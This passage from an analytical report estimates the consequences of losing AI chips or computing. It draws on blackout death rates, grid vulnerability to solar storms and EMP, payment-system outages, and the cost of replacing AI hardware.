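Protective relays detect faults and disconnect parts of the grid before they burn out. EPRI was unsure how damaged relays would behave, or how long power stations could run with damaged controls, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. EPRI had studied only the transmission system, meaning the high-voltage lines and substations, but Horton told the EPRI Journal, in *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, that a real EMP "would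 hit everything".

More than 60 utilities helped pay for the study, and they would have to install any protection that regulators demanded. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warns that governments relying on EPRI's methods would leave the grid unprotected. Graham had complained that an earlier EPRI report "grossly underestimates" the threat, according to Physics Today's *Senate panel explores the EMP threat*. But government weapons laboratories supplied EPRI's scenarios, and its result for transformers agrees with a 1993 government study. EPRI has the better evidence on transformers, but the question is still open for computers and controls, which matter more for a loss of computing. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), which describes a newer model from US national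 laboratories, says that the grid's vulnerability to EMP "is not well known".

### Solar storms and the transformer question

Solar storms are easier to study than electromagnetic pulse attacks because they have happened. On 13 March 1989, a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid in less than two minutes, and more than six million people lost power for nine hours. The storm set off protective equipment that disconnected parts of the grid, and the rest failed without them.

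Quebec regained power the same day because most of its equipment survived. A storm that destroyed transformers would be far worse. *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013), by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimates that a utility without a spare would wait 5 to 16 months for a new one. Estimates of the harm from a severe storm therefore depend mostly on how many transformers it would destroy.

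The most alarming estimate comes from a workshop report that the US National Research Council published in 2008. In one speaker's scenario, a repeat of a great solar storm of 1921 would put more than 300 large transformers at risk and cut power to over 130 million Americans. It would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, and recovery would take 4 to 10 years. Like the 90 percent claim, the recovery time was one person's estimate that was later credited to an institution. Woolsey presented it as an estimate by the National Academy of Sciences, the Council's parent body, and also described the blackout as nationwide.

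Lloyd's modeled a storm like the Carrington Event of 1859, the strongest on record. Lloyd's calculated how hot each transformer would get and treated those above a critical temperature as likely to fail. It estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for 16 days to two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. The range of outage lengths is wide because the number of available spare transformers is uncertain.

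In 2017, Oughton and colleagues instead assumed blackouts of various sizes and calculated the economic loss for each day without power. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025) reports that their worst case covered about 66 percent of the US population. A blackout affecting 23 percent would cost the United States $16.5 billion a day and other countries another $2.2 billion. Losses ranged from $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day across the scenarios. On average, more than half fell outside the blackout area, as factories elsewhere lost suppliers and customers. These figures don't measure how likely any of the blackouts is or how long it would last.

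A newer model produces much smaller blackouts. In *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024), a storm expected once in 250 years cuts power to about 5.7 million Americans and costs $2.04 billion a day, while a once-in-a-century storm cuts power to just over 4 million. A milder storm does not explain the gap with Lloyd's, because Lloyd's expected its storm more often, about once in 150 years. The cost per person, a few hundred dollars a day, is similar to that in Oughton and colleagues' 2017 study, so the difference comes mainly from far fewer people losing power.

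The smaller figure is probably too low because the model counts only overheated transformers. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) points out that the national estimates leave out voltage collapse and cascading failure, which is how Quebec lost its power. Lloyd's also left out voltage collapse. Including these failures would add many people to the total, but most of them would probably be without power for hours or days.

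Transformer damage is still a real danger. Storms in October 2003 damaged twelve transformers in South Africa, which people had thought was too far from the poles to be at risk. Horton warned against applying EPRI's reassuring EMP result to solar storms, which can last for hours and give transformers much longer to heat up. However, EPRI's work suggests that utilities could install temporary transformers within days, according to an article in Power Magazine. If that worked on a large scale, the 4-to-10-year recovery would be very unlikely.

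### Deaths in real blackouts

None of these storm estimates includes deaths. The best evidence on deaths comes from past blackouts that affected large numbers of people.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power. Graham told Congress that protective equipment had prevented any damage to the power system and that power returned within two days. Early reports linked about six deaths in New York City to the blackout. Anderson and Bell (2012) found about 90 more deaths in the city than expected for that time of year, an increase of 28 percent. Some of these additional deaths were from accidents, but most were from disease.

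The difference arises because death certificates rarely mention blackouts. If a man with a weak heart dies after climbing twenty flights of stairs because the lift has stopped, his doctor will record a heart attack.

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and operators had restored the transmission grid in both countries by early the next morning. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, including some from candle fires and generator fumes. At the death rate of New York's blackout, there would have been about 650. The true number is probably in between. Reporters must have missed some deaths, but the day was mild and the blackout was shorter than New York's.

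Puerto Rico is the best example of a long outage. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and crews took about eleven months to reconnect nearly everyone. Three well-known counts of the dead differ enormously:

- **64** was the government's original count, which included only deaths that officials had attributed to the storm.
- **4,645** came from a survey of 3,299 households by Kishore and colleagues (2018), covering the period to the end of December. The households had reported just 38 deaths after the storm, so the true number could have been anywhere from about 800 to 8,500.
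- **2,975** came from researchers at George Washington University, who used all registered deaths up to February 2018. They also allowed for the many people who had left the island, since a smaller population should have had fewer deaths. The government adopted this figure.

The last count is the most reliable of the three, at about 900 deaths per million people, or just under 0.1 percent of the population. The loss of electricity did not cause all of these deaths, because the hurricane also blocked roads and flooded homes. In the survey, about a third of the deaths after the storm followed delayed or interrupted medical care.

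Pry expected most Puerto Ricans to die in a year without power or help. But ships brought food and generators, line crews came from the mainland, and people who needed dialysis could fly to Florida. Because this help came, Puerto Rico's experience does not disprove Pry's prediction, though it does show that most people can survive months without mains electricity if supplies keep arriving.

### How deaths grow with the length of an outage

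The table uses these cases to roughly estimate deaths from longer and larger blackouts. It applies each death rate to 40 million people, Lloyd's upper figure, and to the whole US population of about 340 million.

| Length of outage | Extra deaths per million | If 40 million lose power | If 340 million lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, at New York's rate | 11 | 450 | 3,800 |
| 30 days, at the same daily rate | 340 | 13,500 | 115,000 |
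| Several months, as in Puerto Rico | 900 | 36,000 | 310,000 |
| 1 year without help, by Graham's guess | 900,000 | 36 million | 306 million |

The 30-day row is the least certain of those based on evidence. It assumes that every day is as deadly as the day New York lost power. The US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA) similarly scaled up from the 2003 blackout to 40 million people without power for a month. The death rate might fall as people bought generators and moved in with relatives, or rise as hospitals ran out of diesel.

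Puerto Rico offers a partial check on New York's daily death rate. Households in the survey had gone without electricity for 84 days on average. At New York's rate, that would mean about 950 deaths per million, close to the 900 that researchers found. Some of the agreement must be luck, because New Yorkers were climbing stairs in the heat while Puerto Ricans were dealing with the effects of a hurricane. Still, it suggests that the daily rate did not rise sharply over the first few months, at least while help was arriving.

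Deaths rise a thousandfold between the third row and the fourth, with no measurements in between. An outage twice as long as Puerto Rico's would not by itself produce such a jump. You also have to assume that outside help never comes and that people fail to organise water and food for themselves. The first assumption is reasonable for a worldwide disaster, but the second is much harder to justify for a whole year, though some cities could run out of clean water within days.

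### Which figures apply to a loss of computing

For an **AI-chip loss**, the table gives no deaths unless the grid fails. If the sudden drop in demand from data centres did cause a blackout, it would probably resemble the one in Spain and Portugal. The transformers would be intact and operators would still have their control computers, so the one-day row would apply. The daily economic losses in the solar storm studies don't apply, because they measure the cost of losing electricity.

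An **all-GPU loss** would make a blackout more likely and harder to end. Power stations don't need GPUs to generate electricity, but grid operators would lose the screens that show them the grid's condition. They would work from older instruments and send staff to substations. A restart that took Spain and Portugal less than a day could take several days, so the death rate might lie between the first two rows. If the power stayed on, none of these rows would apply.

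If the grid keeps running after a **general computing loss**, the estimates for hospitals, emergency calls and food are a better guide than any EMP study. If the grid fails, the figures in the 30-day and Puerto Rico rows are probably too low for outages of those lengths, because no unaffected mainland would be sending help. Adding the hospital estimates to the blackout figures would count some people twice, since the blackout figures already include patients who died in hospital.

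The solar storm studies' recovery times of months or years don't apply to a loss of computing, because they come from waiting for new transformers. Transformers are mostly steel, copper and oil, and would survive the loss of every chip. Recovery would depend on whether people could run the grid without computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and disabled some of the control systems. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, then ran parts of the network that way for months.

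Ukraine's engineers had an older grid that they knew how to operate by hand, and their phones and vans still worked. Many newer substations depend on digital relays, which are small computers. If those failed too, engineers could not safely restore full power until they had replaced them. The factories that make relays would need electricity and working computers.

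## What happens when payment, clearing and trading systems stop?

Most money exists only as entries in banks' computers, so a general computing loss would stop nearly all payments at once, even in a town with electricity and full shops. Past payment system failures usually lasted less than a day and did little lasting harm. But in those cases, banks could still read or rebuild their records, and a central bank with working computers could lend them whatever money they were missing.

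Payments would keep running if the world lost only its AI chips. Losing all GPUs would end payment by phone and probably disable shop terminals with touchscreens, but banks could still pay one another.

### From purchase to final payment

Suppose a woman buys a pair of shoes by card. The shop's terminal sends a request through the shop's bank and the card network to her own bank, which checks her balance and approves the payment. This takes a second or two, and no money has yet moved between the banks. Later the shop's bank submits the day's sales, and the card network works out what each bank owes. If Bank A's customers spent $10 million at shops that use Bank B, and Bank B's customers spent $9 million at shops that use Bank A, then Bank A owes only the $1 million difference. This calculation is called clearing. Settlement usually follows within a day or two, when the banks pay what they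 owe, often by moving money between their accounts at the central bank.

A share trade has similar steps. A man orders ten shares on his phone, his broker passes the order to an exchange, and the exchange's computer matches it with someone selling at that price. A clearing house then steps in between the two sides to protect each from the other's bankruptcy, and nets the day's trades. In the United States, a central depository moves the shares to the buyer's broker on the next business day, while the money goes the other way. The depository usually lists only the broker, so the best evidence that the man owns ten shares is in the broker's computers.

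The harm from a stoppage depends on how far each transaction has got. If the computers fail before a shopper's bank approves her payment for a pair of shoes, she leaves without them. If they fail after approval, she has the shoes but the shop is still waiting for its money. An investor may have agreed a price for shares he does not yet own, and their market price could change a great deal before he gets them.

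### Why one bank's failure leaves others short

Banks pay out far more in a day than they keep on hand, because they count on money coming in. In August 2001, American banks sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which was more than a hundred times the roughly $15 billion they held in their accounts there.

McAndrews and Potter (2002), in *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*, use an example of three banks to show how a computer failure at one bank can stop another from paying its debts. Banks A and B start the day with $50 each, and C has nothing. A owes B $50, B owes C $75, and C owes A $50. Normally they pay in that order, and $100 of money settles $175 of debts. If B's computers fail after A has paid, B holds the whole $100 and can't send any of it. C then can't pay A, even though C's own computers and finances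 are fine. B can still receive money while its computers are down because the sender starts each Fedwire payment and the Federal Reserve records it.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, estimated how far such a shortage would spread. For every working day of 2018, they removed all the payments that one of the five most active banks had actually sent over Fedwire, then recalculated how much money every other bank would have had at the end of the day. They called a bank impaired if it ended the day more than two standard deviations below its own recent average.

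On average, about 6 percent of banks became impaired, but they included some of the largest and held 38 percent of all bank assets, excluding those of the bank that had failed. In the journal version (Eisenbach and colleagues, 2022), the average share of assets is 31 percent. An impaired bank is unusually short of cash but far from bankrupt, and it could normally borrow overnight.

In another version of the model, worried banks hold on to their cash. Each bank stops paying once its shortfall during the day exceeds the worst it had in 2018. This barely changes how many banks become impaired, but the banks that are still working withhold payments worth about three-quarters of a day's US economic output. Including the failed bank's own payments, the total can exceed two and a half days' output. These amounts don't measure lost production, because most of the missing payments are between financial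 firms, such as loans from one bank to another.

If the bank stayed down for five days and nobody intervened, the shortfall would grow from $122 billion to about $1 trillion, and 37 percent of banks would run out of money at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve would almost certainly intervene, so the dollar figures are best read as estimates of how much it would have to lend.

The model is a poor guide to a general computing loss because it assumes that one bank fails while the others keep paying. If every bank stopped together, none would accumulate payments from the others, and hardly any would count as impaired. Yet customers would be much worse off, since nobody could receive wages or buy food by card. The shortages in the model would appear later, when some banks had restarted and were waiting for payments from others that had not.

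### How central banks kept payments moving

In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York short of money. The bank handled trades in US government bonds for Wall Street brokers, paying sellers for the bonds and then passing them on to buyers, who paid it back. *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) describes how the bank's new software failed when it reached 32,000 transactions on 20 November. The fault damaged the database, so the bank no longer knew where to send the bonds. But bonds kept arriving, and the Federal Reserve kept taking the money for them out of the bank's account. By 8:30 in the evening of 21 November, the bank had overdrawn its account by nearly $30 billion.

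The New York Fed kept its systems open until after two in the morning so that the bank could deliver some bonds and raise money. It then lent the bank $22.6 billion overnight, one and a half times the bank's total assets, and took customers' bonds as part of the collateral. The bank fixed the fault and repaid the loan the next day. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that letting the bank's clearing business close could have caused "at worst a chain reaction of losses".

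The attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted the same bank for about a week. It had to evacuate its headquarters and main operations centre near the World Trade Center, and the connections to its backup sites were unreliable. At one point it was $100 billion behind on its payments (Lacker, 2003, *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001*). J.P. Morgan Chase, the other main bank for settling bond trades, had been moving some of its work to Florida and carried on from there.

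The Federal Reserve's emergency loans to banks reached $45.5 billion on 12 September 2001, compared with the usual $59 million (Neely, 2001). It lent tens of billions more to bond dealers each day. It also credited banks on the normal schedule for cheques delayed by grounded aircraft, in effect lending them $47 billion on the Thursday. The New York Stock Exchange stayed closed until the following Monday.

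Europe's outages were shorter but affected the central banks' own system. On 23 October 2020 a software defect in a network device stopped TARGET2, which euro area banks used for large payments. The outage lasted almost 10 hours according to the ECB (2020), or about 11 according to a later review. The backup site failed to start, so engineers had to move the whole system to another region (Finextra, *Target2 experiences total system failure, Sepa payments delayed*). The central banks kept Friday's payment day open until 3:30 on Saturday morning and, by their own account, processed every queued payment before closing it (BTW Media).

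TARGET2's successor, T2, failed on 27 February 2025 because of defective hardware. Reuters reported an interruption of roughly seven hours, though a linked system for settling share and bond trades had begun to slow earlier that morning. Technicians first misdiagnosed the fault, according to Reuters' *EU lawmakers voice doubts about digital euro after ECB outage* (2025). The broken part had several backups, but none took over, an ECB official admitted in Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). The ECB told banks to keep queuing payments, postponed the day's deadlines and kept an emergency channel open. Some people received their wages, pensions and welfare payments late, according to Daily Sabah, and one large securities firm still had minor problems the next day.

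In 2021 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the 2020 failures and made 18 recommendations. The ECB finished overhauling the system and its crisis plans shortly before the 2025 outage. The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026) reports that T2 had two more short outages, on 29 June and 6 July 2026, both caused by the same software update. Engineers can make such failures less frequent, but this record gives little reason to expect them to stop.

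### Delays, lost records and bank runs

A delayed payment leaves everyone's balance unchanged, but if a bank loses its records, nobody can be sure what the balances were. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that an emergency loan would not solve this problem, because the bank would still have to know which customers to pay. They also calculated that if the payments missing after one day never arrived, the worst-hit 5 percent of impaired banks would each lose at least 37 percent of their core capital, the owners' money that protects depositors. The Bank of England made damaged payment data the subject of its 2022 cyber stress test.

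The aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks gives some idea of how hard it is to rebuild records. That morning, dealers had already agreed to about $500 billion in short-term loans against government bonds and $80 billion in bond sales. The clearing house often had details from only one side of a deal, and staff spent weeks reconciling them. Its chief operating officer told Time that, because data lines were down, he had to send the Bank of New York records of $400 billion in deals by taxi. That worked because the clearing house could still produce the records and the bank could eventually process them.

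After a general computing loss, many records would probably survive on disks and tapes that nobody could read. Customers with recent paper statements could prove roughly what they had owned, but those with only online statements would have to wait until engineers built or repaired a machine that could read the bank's disks. Deposit insurance would not help in the meantime, because the insurer needs the same records to know whom to compensate.

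In a bank run, customers rush to withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail or others will withdraw first. A computer failure can make a run less likely, since nobody can withdraw ahead of others if the bank can't pay anyone. But Eisenbach and colleagues warn that customers who are unsure how far the trouble has spread might withdraw from parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks.

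There was no bank run in September 2001, although some banks limited withdrawals and one New York credit union set a limit of $500. Cash held outside banks rose by only $1.6 billion in the first two days. McAndrews and Potter note that everyone knew what had caused the trouble and few people thought it had seriously weakened any bank. Lacker adds that it was lucky the banks were in fairly good health at the time. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) observe in *When It Rains, It Pours* that researchers tend to treat computer attacks and financial weakness as independent.

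They would not be independent if someone destroyed the world's AI chips. AI share prices would fall, and customers might doubt any bank that had lent heavily to AI companies. Those customers could move their money in minutes because their banking apps would still work. A run is therefore the most plausible of these three dangers if the world loses its AI chips, and perhaps the least plausible in the first days after it loses computing in general.

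### Is a short stop cheap?

Short outages arguably do little damage, because a payment made tomorrow is nearly as good as one made today. After the 2020 outage, Europe's central banks cleared the queue of delayed payments before the payment day closed. In 1985, a failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver tens of billions of dollars in bonds, but it paid only about $4.6 million in interest on its overnight loan, at an annual rate of 7.5 percent.

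However, the interest does not measure the risk the Federal Reserve took or the harm to other traders. On the second day, the New York Fed stopped accepting bond transfers for the bank for about an hour and a half, and some other firms became less willing or able to trade bonds with one another. Ennis and Price also note that the bank's rate was below the market rate for overnight loans. If banks expect cheap rescues, they have less reason to pay for reliable computers, so one inexpensive failure can make others more likely.

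Some delays also outlast the fault that caused them. Failures to deliver US government bonds on time rose from $1.7 billion a day before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to $190 billion a day in the week ending 19 September. They stayed high after most computers were working again. The New York Fed explains that investors were reluctant to lend bonds, and that interest rates were so low that continuing to miss a delivery cost about as much as borrowing a bond to complete it. The problem ended only after the US Treasury held a special sale of ten-year bonds in October.

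Outside finance, people make some missed purchases later but never make others. Someone who wanted shoes can buy them the next week, but a café that couldn't take cards on Tuesday will not sell twice as many lunches on Wednesday. A worker paid a day late may miss a rent payment and owe a fee.

The claim that a stop only postpones payments holds up well for up to about a day, if the records are sound and the central bank can lend, but it is doubtful for a week. In the New York Fed simulation, the shortfall on the fifth day was eight times as large as on the first, so the strain grew faster than the delay. If the computers never came back, the banks could never make the payments.

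### A worldwide attack on payments

Lloyd's has estimated the cost of a longer and wider failure. In its scenario, described in *Illuminating cyber crime*, a cyberattack reaches tens of thousands of financial networks at once. For days or weeks, customers can't pay for goods, banks can't clear payments, and banks stop lending to each other.

In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's puts the average loss to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years. Losses range from $2.3 trillion in the mildest version, which has a 1-in-30 chance, to $16 trillion in the most severe, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The average loss is less than 1 percent of what the world would produce in five years, and the most severe loss is about 3 percent. The United States would lose the most, at $1.1 trillion on average, followed by China at $470 billion.

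The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* objects that the scenario requires several unprecedented attacks on independent systems to succeed together. Lloyd's partly agrees, since it calls the outcome extreme and notes that payment companies mostly run their own software and have little in common. The 1-in-30 chance therefore looks high. But the objection concerns the scenario's probability, and a general loss of computing already assumes that independent systems fail together.

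The more serious problem with applying the estimate here is that Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year. Companies in its scenario can clean or replace their computers and load their backups. Without that recovery, even $16 trillion could be much too low.

Official warnings mostly concern smaller events. In April 2024 the International Monetary Fund warned that extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That is less than a thousandth of the average loss in the Lloyd's scenario. European supervisors counted 3,383 major computer incidents at financial firms in 2025, and only about 10 percent involved cybersecurity, according to NoCash. Banks therefore have plenty of practice recovering from ordinary faults but very little working without computers.

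### Safeguards that need working computers

Most financial safeguards either provide extra time or move work to another machine. After a general computing loss, there might be no other machine available to take over the work.

| Safeguard | What it does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Closing banks or markets | Stops new debts building up while staff look for the fault | Nothing to close them, but computers to reopen them |
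| Emergency lending | Replaces the money that missing payments would have brought in | The central bank's accounts and the borrower's means of paying others |
| Offline card payments | Let shops take small payments without a network | The chips in the card and terminal, and later a bank that can collect the money |
| Data vaults | Keep protected copies of account records | A computer that can read them |
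| Banknotes | Let people pay with no network at all | Bank staff who know how much each customer may withdraw |

Emergency lending has the best record of these measures, but the Federal Reserve made its loans in 1985 and 2001 as entries in its own payment system, which was still working. A central bank that had lost its computers could not lend in the same way. Data vaults protect against damaged records, as do copies kept abroad, which helped some bank customers in the Gulf in 2026. Both would be useless without working computers to load the data onto.

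Cash would help for a while. In September 2001 the Federal Reserve held $157 billion of banknotes in storage, or about $550 for each American. That might cover a household's food for some weeks, if lorries could deliver the notes and banks could decide who was entitled to them.

People can also trade on trust. In 1970 a labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months, and people kept paying one another with cheques that no bank could clear until the dispute ended. Shopkeepers and pub owners often knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. When the banks reopened, they still had their ledgers and could work through the backlog. A supermarket chain could not judge millions of strangers this way, and a foreign grain supplier would have little reason to accept their cheques.

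## How large would the economic loss from the AI chips themselves be?

If the world lost only its AI chips, and banks, hospitals and power grids kept running, replacing the chips would cost roughly $600 billion, or half a percent of annual world output. Stock markets could lose many times that amount, because investors value AI companies mostly for their expected future profits, which would depend on whether the companies could rebuild.

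The four losses to consider are the equipment, the output it would have produced, the value of the companies built on it, and the debt secured on it. They overlap, so adding them up would count the same money several times. Suppose a company owns $10 billion of chips, owes $6 billion for them and is worth $30 billion on the stock market. Its share price already reflects the chips and what they are expected to earn, while the debt affects how shareholders and lenders divide the loss.

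### Replacing the equipment

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. The market researcher TrendForce puts the 2026 total for nine American and Chinese companies at $957 billion and expects more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These sums are much larger than the cost of the chips because they also cover land, buildings, ordinary servers and Amazon's warehouses.

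Sales of AI servers are a better guide. TrendForce expects them to approach $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold that year, as it has been doing, the new servers will have 1.5 times the computing power of everything installed at the end of 2026. Replacing the 2026 stock at 2027 prices would therefore cost about $600 billion. Sales of GPU servers in the second quarter of 2026 imply that replacing the smaller stock of that summer would cost about $430 billion, excluding Google's TPUs.

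Chip prices could rise or fall. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds that the computing power a dollar buys in leading AI chips has risen 49 percent a year, according to 冯 (2026), *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But the OECD also finds that the AI boom has caused bottlenecks and made some components more expensive. If every owner needed replacements at once, they would bid against one another for the same chips.

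### How long rebuilding would take

If the stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year and nobody retires any, the stock a year ago was 1/*g* of its present size, so the past year's output makes up 1 − 1/*g* of today's stock. Replacing the whole stock at that rate would take 1/(1 − 1/*g*) years. For *g* = 2.5, the past year's output is 60 percent of the stock, and replacing all of it would take about 1.7 years.

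That estimate is cautious, because factories in a growing industry produce more at the end of the year than their average for the year. If they held output at its latest level, rebuilding would take 1/ln *g* years. If output kept growing as before, rebuilding would take ln 2/ln *g* years, or about nine months.

| Yearly growth of the stock | At last year's average output | At the latest output | If output keeps growing |
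|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 2.5-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

All of these figures assume that the factories survive and their customers can pay. Any chips in warehouses that also survived would shorten the delay. The buildings and power connections would still be there, so owners would avoid some of the hold-ups that slow new sites. In one such hold-up, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data centre capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

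Several things could make rebuilding slower. Some chipmakers use GPUs to prepare the patterns they print on silicon, and would have to use CPUs instead. A fire might have ruined the cooling and wiring as well as the chips. Banks might refuse to lend for new chips until they knew what had destroyed the old ones, and a company that feared a second attack might not order any.

If rebuilding went well, the effect of a single loss would shrink over time. If chip output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock after two years would be only about 16 percent smaller than without the loss.

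### The output lost in the meantime

Nobody has measured how much the world would produce without AI. The International Monetary Fund's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026) estimated that AI could raise world output by 0.3 percent in 2026 if it began to deliver the productivity gains its makers promise. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so losing a gain of that size for a year would cost about $360 billion.

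The gain so far may be smaller. Fewer than 10 percent of people use AI daily at work, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised work around it, according to the OECD's December 2026 outlook, as reported in Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). On the other hand, output figures barely include the value of a free chatbot that helps a student with calculus. They would also leave out some of the disruption at a firm whose staff had forgotten how to work without AI.

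Investment in AI is easier to measure, but it's a poor guide to the loss. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4 percent (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026)). PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports an estimate that AI accounts for about a third of that growth.

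Much of the equipment comes from abroad, though, and gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country makes. When an American company buys a billion dollars of servers from Taiwan, the purchase adds a billion to investment and the import subtracts a billion. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that the two roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. If American companies stopped buying chips, much of the lost output would therefore be in the countries that make them.

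If the companies rebuilt instead, GDP might rise even though the world was poorer, because GDP counts the new chips but does not subtract the destroyed ones.

### Share prices and household spending

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It would have almost nothing to sell without AI chips. But if it could replace the chips within two years and borrow enough to survive until then, it would still have its staff, its methods and most of its expected future profits. Nvidia might gain, since every customer would need new chips.

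It is harder to say how much of the whole stock market depends on AI, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell advertising, groceries and office software. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* noted that a small group of AI-related companies had driven part of the rise in share prices.

Those prices can collapse while every chip still works. On 5 November 2026, the seven largest American technology companies lost $1 trillion in value, including more than $440 billion at Nvidia (International Business Times' *Magnificent Seven Lost $1 Trillion in Tech Rout* (2026)). Later that month, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in a week, before prices partly recovered (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). The Nasdaq loss was over six times the estimated cost of replacing all the chips.

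People who lose money on shares tend to spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2019) studies this effect by comparing areas of the United States where people own different amounts of shares. The comparison helps to separate the effect of share prices from other changes in the national economy.

The economist Dean Baker uses the conventional estimate that people spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. In *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026), a 30 percent fall in American shares would destroy $24 trillion of wealth and cut yearly spending by $720 billion, a little over 2 percent of GDP. Baker expects that this, together with an end to the AI investment boom, would almost certainly cause a recession. Jason Furman, another economist, estimates that the effect has been only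 1 cent since the pandemic, which would reduce the cut to $240 billion. Furman notes that Americans are not spending an unusually large share of GDP despite huge gains on shares. Baker replies that people may have put some of those gains into homes, which official figures count as investment rather than consumption.

By contrast, Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, find that the wealth effect has grown stronger over time. They model falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in American shares and project large cuts in spending. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) expects a fall in share prices to slow the economy but not shrink it. It uses a wealth effect of 2.7 cents per dollar, close to Baker's figure, but considers a loss of about $3 trillion, an eighth of Baker's. The Econbrowser and Baker estimates therefore differ mainly in how far shares might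 fall.

Much of the reduced spending would come from the rich. Moody's research reported by Fortune (2025) found that the top 10 percent of earners accounted for half of American spending in the second quarter of 2025. They could cancel a holiday or keep an old car without going hungry, but workers who depend on their spending, such as hotel cleaners, might lose their jobs.

Forecasts for the whole world also depend on what accompanies the fall in share prices. In an IMF scenario, a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter lending reduce world growth by 0.4 percent. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated that a 20 percent fall in American shares, combined with a temporary halt to data centre investment, would reduce world output by 1.3 percent, or $1.6 trillion, in the first year, according to 冯. The Bloomberg scenario is closer to the loss of all AI chips, but investment would halt only if owners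 couldn't or wouldn't rebuild. In a forecast described by CFR, a 30 percent fall in American shares has "rather benign" longer-term effects, under standard assumptions about how the economy responds.

### Debt secured on missing chips

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that financing for AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit. It puts their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar.

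Much of the borrowing is indirect. A cloud company can have a separate company borrow money, buy chips and lease them to it. The cloud company then pays rent, and may guarantee the loan without recording all of it among its own debts. If the chips were destroyed, the lender's collateral would be scrap. The lease and the guarantee would determine whether the cloud company still had to pay, and legal disputes over that could last years.

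The $4 trillion does not measure lenders' losses, which would depend on whether borrowers had other income. Google could repay a great deal from advertising, but a small company that only rented out chips would probably go bankrupt. Such a company might be in trouble even without an attack, because better chips keep reducing the value of old ones. The OECD warns that this can weaken indebted firms and make it harder for them to borrow, and losing every chip would do the same damage overnight.

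Investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares might also have to sell other assets to repay their loans. The Bank warns that in a severe shock they could sell government bonds, which would raise governments' borrowing costs just as people were asking them for help. The effects on other markets were limited in November, but investors knew then that the chips still existed.

### Insurance and who pays

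Insurance works well when only a small share of the insured property is destroyed at once. Insured losses from natural disasters worldwide have exceeded $100 billion annually in recent years, so a claim for $600 billion of chips would be several times larger than the industry is used to paying. Many insurers would also refuse to pay, because ordinary property policies exclude war.

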